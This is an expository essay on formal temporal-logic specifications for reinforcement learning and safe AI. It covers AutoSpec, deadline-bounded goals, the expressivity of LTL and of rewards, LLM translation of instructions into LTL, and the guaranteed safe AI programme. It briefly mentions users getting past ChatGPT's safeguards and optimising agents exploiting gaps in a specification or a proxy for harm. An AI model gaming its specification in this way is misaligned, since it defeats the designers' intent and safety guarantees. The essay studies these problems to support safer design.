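An agent may fail at a task because the formula gives it too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that rewrites the formula when this happens. It works with SpectRL, a language for tasks of the form "reach this region while staying inside that one". A designer can put these tasks in sequence or offer them as alternatives. Ambadkar and colleagues call SpectRL finitary because a finite trajectory can confirm success. By the 2021 theorem's definition, however, "reach this region" is non-finitary unless it has a deadline.

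AutoSpec draws the task as a graph of regions, and a learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample trajectories and tries four changes in order:

- It shrinks the target to the part that the agent has reached, and extends the forbidden area around places where it failed.
- It adds a waypoint where successful trajectories were halfway.
- It separates the starting points that led to success from those that did not.
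- It adds a route through another region of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one, so a policy's success rate on the new formula is a lower bound on its success rate on the old one. The best policy for the new formula may be worse than the best policy for the old one, because the new formula rules out some trajectories that satisfy the old one.

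In one nine-room environment, part of the target region was a trap. Removing the trap from the target raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent. In another, where the journey was too long for a single policy to learn reliably, adding a waypoint raised the success rate from 20 to 90 per cent. On a longer task with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from nearly 0 to about 60 per cent when used with DiRL, an algorithm that trains the edges systematically. In a version with random walls and targets, it raised success from 20 to about 60 per cent, and the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

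AutoSpec could not help on the 100-room task when used with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all edges at once, because three of the later edges had no successful trajectories from which to compute a change. The mirrored environments would cause the same problem. At p = 0.000001, nearly all of the first thousand trajectories of 100 steps would end where they began, and rewriting the formula could not reveal which action leads to the target.

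## What the distinction means for choosing an agent's goals

AutoSpec only makes formulas stricter, so any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. A deadline also makes an F goal stricter, but it weakens a prohibition such as G ¬water, because a robot that stays dry up to step H may be under water at step H + 1.

### "Never" and "not for H steps"

The deadline gives the designer a PAC guarantee for the first H steps. Like discounting, it also lets the learner compare routes when every policy eventually fails. Over 100 steps, a route with a failure risk of 0.001 per step has value 0.90, and one with a risk of 0.01 per step has value 0.37.

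In exchange, the designer can no longer specify what should happen after step H. If one way of driving wears out the brakes just after the deadline and another doesn't, both can be optimal, and the goal doesn't favor the second.

It is tempting to apply the finite goal again and again. As a formula, "at every step, no water for the next H steps" is equivalent to G ¬water, so repeating the goal forever brings back the non-finitary formula and loses the guarantee. Repeating it a fixed number of times keeps the guarantee but lets the risk build up. If each window of H steps has an independent failure chance of 0.001, the chance of no failure over 1,000 windows is

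0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To get through 1,000 windows with probability 0.99, the robot needs a failure chance of about 0.00001 per window. In the sample bound for finitary formulas, lowering ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 multiplies the 1/ε² term by 10,000.

The other tolerance, δ, does not build up this way, because the robot is trained only once. But if training goes wrong, the robot has a bad policy in every window.

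The calculation also assumes that every window begins in the same state as the first. The PAC guarantee covers only trajectories from the starting state s₀, but a robot may begin its second window on a slippery tile beside the water. The assumption is reasonable if the robot returns to its dock after each shift and someone restores it to the same condition. In that case, "stay dry for one shift" may already be close to what the designer wanted.

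### How long should the deadline be?

If a task has a natural length, such as the duration of a flight, a shift or a battery charge, that length is a good first choice for H, though it can be too short or too long.

The deadline has to cover delayed effects. If a robot knocks a pipe loose at step 90 and the floor floods at step 500, a goal with a 100-step deadline does not count the flood. The designer can extend the deadline past the last action, or forbid the cause ("never touch the pipe") as well as the effect.

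A deadline can also be too long to be useful. Over 10,000 steps, the route with a risk of 0.001 per step succeeds with probability about 0.00005, and the route with a risk of 0.01 has a probability even closer to zero. Both routes are then within ε = 0.01 of optimal, so the learner may choose either.

The deadline and ε together determine which risks the guarantee can exclude. A constant risk of p per step gives a failure chance of roughly pH within a deadline of H steps, when pH is small. If some policy carries no risk, a guarantee with H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 therefore rules out constant risks much above 0.00001 per step. A robot with a risk of 0.00001 per step would have only a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving another million steps.

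Longer deadlines require more samples. If the automaton has to count the steps, doubling the deadline H multiplies the two terms of the sample bound by 16 and 64. This scaling may be far too pessimistic, since the simple learner in the mirrored environments needed only twice as many samples when H doubled.

H is measured in decisions rather than seconds, so an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps at ten decisions per second but 28,800 at one per second. The slower rate reduces the bound by factors of 10,000 and a million, but the robot may then cross a puddle between two observations.

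Sometimes a condition on the last step can recover "never". Let Xᴴ stand for H copies of X, and take the goal

G≤H ¬water ∧ Xᴴ docked

This goal is still finitary. If a docked robot switches itself off and cannot get wet, every run that achieves the goal also satisfies G ¬water, so the probability of achieving it is a lower bound on the success probability of the original goal. No number of samples can establish that the dock is safe, so that knowledge has to come from the dock's design.

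### What LTL can and cannot state

LTL is a poor fit for some goals for reasons other than learnability. The table covers the case where the labels record everything the goal mentions, including any tiles and actions.

| Goal | Can one LTL formula state it? |
|---|---|
| Use at most one of two shortcuts | Yes |
| Reach the flag dry, then retrace your steps | No |
| The same, within 30 steps | Yes, but the formula is very long |
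| Reach the flag, and the sooner the better | No |
| Spend as much time as possible at the charger | No |
| Keep the risk of harm below 1 per cent, and treat all lower risks alike | No |

The second and third goals come from Yang. Retracing a path requires memory that grows with the path's length. An automaton for an LTL formula has finitely many states, but there are infinitely many paths to the flag. At least two of them must therefore leave a deterministic automaton in the same state, which doesn't record which of the two the robot should retrace. With a limit of 30 steps, there are finitely many paths, so a formula can list them all.

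Ordinary rewards also have limits. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks have no matching reward function on the environment's states and actions.

One of their examples has two states with two actions each. Every deterministic policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward function can make only the three acceptable policies optimal. If all three are optimal, switching to the second action doesn't lower the return in either state, so switching in both doesn't lower it either, and the unacceptable policy is also optimal. LTL can exclude just that policy with the formula G ¬b₁ ∨ G ¬b₂, where b₁ and b₂ mark the use of the second action in each state,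 provided the agent keeps visiting both states. This is the first goal in the table.

Richer rewards or a different agent state can close some of these gaps. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample by constructing a different state for the agent. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some combination of several reward functions.

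*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) makes a much broader comparison, covering 17 ways of specifying objectives. It calls one formalism at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. It considers only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone.

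By this measure, LTL and discounted reward can each express goals that the other cannot. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one trajectory, and an LTL formula is either true or false of it, so at least two of any three such policies must tie. By contrast, a discounted reward can rank a robot that reaches the flag at step 5 above one that arrives at step 10, and both above one that never arrives.

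In the other direction, suppose a robot next to the flag moves onto it with probability x at each step and otherwise waits. For F goal, every policy with x above 0 has value 1, and the policy with x = 0 has value 0. No discounted reward machine can produce this ranking, because its values change continuously with x. If they are equal for every x above 0, the value at x = 0 must be the same. The jump at x = 0 allows the LTL value to be completely independent of how quickly the robot reaches the flag. The jump is also closely related to the discontinuity that makes F goal unlearnable.

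No objective that gives each trajectory a number and averages the results can express the last goal in the table, as Subramani and colleagues show for a similar threshold. An agent that maximises satisfaction probability always prefers 0.99999 to 0.9999, however much time or money the improvement takes. A designer who considers 0.9999 safe enough has to state the threshold outside the formula, for example as a constraint on a second objective.

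A designer who needs only the best policy can ignore ties among bad ones. Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of all policies because training often stops short of the best one, and a useful objective should still reward improvement when that happens. Abel and colleagues describe a grid with a goal and a fire, where an agent that walks into the fire is worse than one that stays at the start. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬fire gives both agents the value 0. To distinguish them, a designer needs a second formula or a reward function.

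### Who decides what counts as harm?

A formula such as G ¬harm is short because it leaves the difficult part, deciding what counts as harm, to the labelling function. Yang calls this function a classifier, and every theorem about learning LTL assumes its output is correct. If the classifier misses a puddle on the shortest route, better training makes the robot more likely to find that route and go through the puddle.

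False alarms cause a different problem, which is worse without a deadline. Suppose the label comes from a sensor that wrongly reports harm once in 10,000 steps on average, whatever the agent does. Over 1,000 steps, about 10 per cent of harmless runs count as failures. Without a deadline, a false alarm is certain, so every policy has the same value, 0.

The classifier is easy to build for some properties, such as a collision or a locked door, which a designer can define and usually detect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) contrasts such cases with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world that may not be in the conversation. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree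 about borderline cases of harm.

A designer can use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints. But a proxy that tracks harm in ordinary use may stop doing so once an agent optimises it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at planning. They also suggest defining safety for the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, it is easier to say that a car must not hit anyone than to define correct recognition of every object on the road.

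### Translating instructions into formulas

Most people who give instructions to machines do not write LTL, so researchers have tried to have language models do it for them. AutoSafeLTL, which Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) present in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, also checks the result against a set of safety rules:

1. A language model turns the instruction into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that into a refined formula.
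2. A second model replaces the formula's atomic propositions with the closest matches from the safety rules. For example, it changes "go_straight_500m" to "straight_500m".
3. A program checks the syntax, converts the formula and the rules into Büchi automata, and tests whether every sequence that satisfies the formula also satisfies the rules.
4. If not, the program produces a counterexample. A third model explains it, and the first model revises the formula.

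Li and colleagues report that none of the final formulas for a set of navigation instructions violated the rules. This guarantee about the relation between two sets of formulas doesn't depend on the language model's logic, but it doesn't show that a formula means what the user meant. A contradiction such as a ∧ ¬a passes the inclusion test for any rules, because no sequence satisfies it. Translating the formula back into English makes such a result less likely but doesn't rule it out. Matching propositions also relies on a language model's judgement, and a wrong match could make the test compare unrelated things.

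Li and colleagues take the rules as an input and assume that someone has already written them correctly. Their running example shows how hard this is. The rule has the form G(p → q) → G r, where p means that the car goes straight for 500 metres or turns right, q is the chain "right_turn → straight_500m → left_turn", and r means that the car has gone straight for a kilometre and arrived.

The arrows in q seem to stand for "and then", but in LTL they mean "if … then". Read literally, the rule absurdly requires a car that never turns right to be arriving at its destination at every moment, because such a car makes G(p → q) true. A formula can comply with this rule and have nothing to do with road safety.

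The translation also determines whether the learner can have a PAC guarantee. "Stay out of the laboratory" could mean until the current errand is over, until six o'clock or forever. Only the six o'clock version is finitary, because it has a fixed time limit. Assuming "forever" gives the learner a goal without that guarantee, and adding a time limit may drop part of the instruction, so it would be better for the translator to ask the user.

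### The case for formal goals in AI safety

Yang argues that a truly safe and aligned AI system needs a formal objective that reflects the user's intent and a way to learn policies for that objective with guarantees. Reward functions learned from human feedback have been very successful in language models, but in Yang's view they provide neither a formal statement of the true goal nor much assurance that the agent will achieve it. Yang accepts that these requirements are too strict for tasks such as writing something funny, or where outperforming the average human is enough. The argument is about high-stakes uses such as driving, healthcare and finance.

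Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The specification may be a temporal formula, but it doesn't have to be.

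Their case starts from the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An adversary may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is encouraging for engineering theory in general, but an optimising agent in effect searches for gaps in its specification, which a bridge doesn't do.

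One objection to the programme is that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee in proportion. If an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that good models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

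The second reply is the weakest. A capable system might have a good model that no one can inspect, but the programme needs one that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and verifying the system against the whole list. This is sound but can be very restrictive. If the model allows pedestrians to step into the road at any moment, a car may have to stand still for anyone to prove that it will never hit one.

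Another objection is that proving even simple software properties requires highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since 2024. Easier proofs make the verifier more practical, but they do not correct a missing transition in the world model or a bad definition of harm.

### What the learnability theorem implies for this programme

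The 2021 theorem shows that a learner with only samples cannot meet Yang's second requirement when the goal is "never cause harm", however well someone has defined harm.

The theorem does not limit verification against a known model. If the list of possible transitions contains no path to water under a given policy, that policy satisfies G ¬water with probability 1, whatever the transition probabilities are. The proof still holds if the list includes transitions that never occur in reality, since removing them cannot create a path to water, but a transition missing from the list can invalidate it. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to overestimate the possible effects where feasible.

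The theorem becomes relevant again when the model is learned from data. Suppose a room floods with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step. After a million observations, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the learner has never seen a flood, and a model built from the observed transitions would leave it out. A verifier can then correctly prove that a robot in the modelled room stays dry forever, even though the probability of this in the real room is 0. Alur and colleagues showed that planning has the same problem, since the best policy in a model arbitrarily close to the real environment can have value 0 in that environment.

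With a deadline, the error stays small. The chance of a flood within a million steps is about 0.001, so the proof overstates the robot's safety by only that much. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general version of this calculation in a footnote. If a policy provably meets a specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

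(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is again 0.37, and for any fixed ε above 0 it goes to 0 as n grows. An approximately correct model can therefore support a useful guarantee for a finitary goal. To prove "never", someone has to know from physics, the hardware's design or some other source besides the samples that certain transitions are impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept asymptotic guarantees, which exist for LTL, as a form of quantitative assurance. But on their 0 to 10 scale for verifiers, they consider at least level 8 necessary for strong guarantees, and level 8 requires a bound that applies after a finite amount of testing. Samples alone cannot provide such a bound for a non-finitary goal in an unknown environment. A designer can get one by adding a deadline to the goal or by justifying a value for a number such as p_min.
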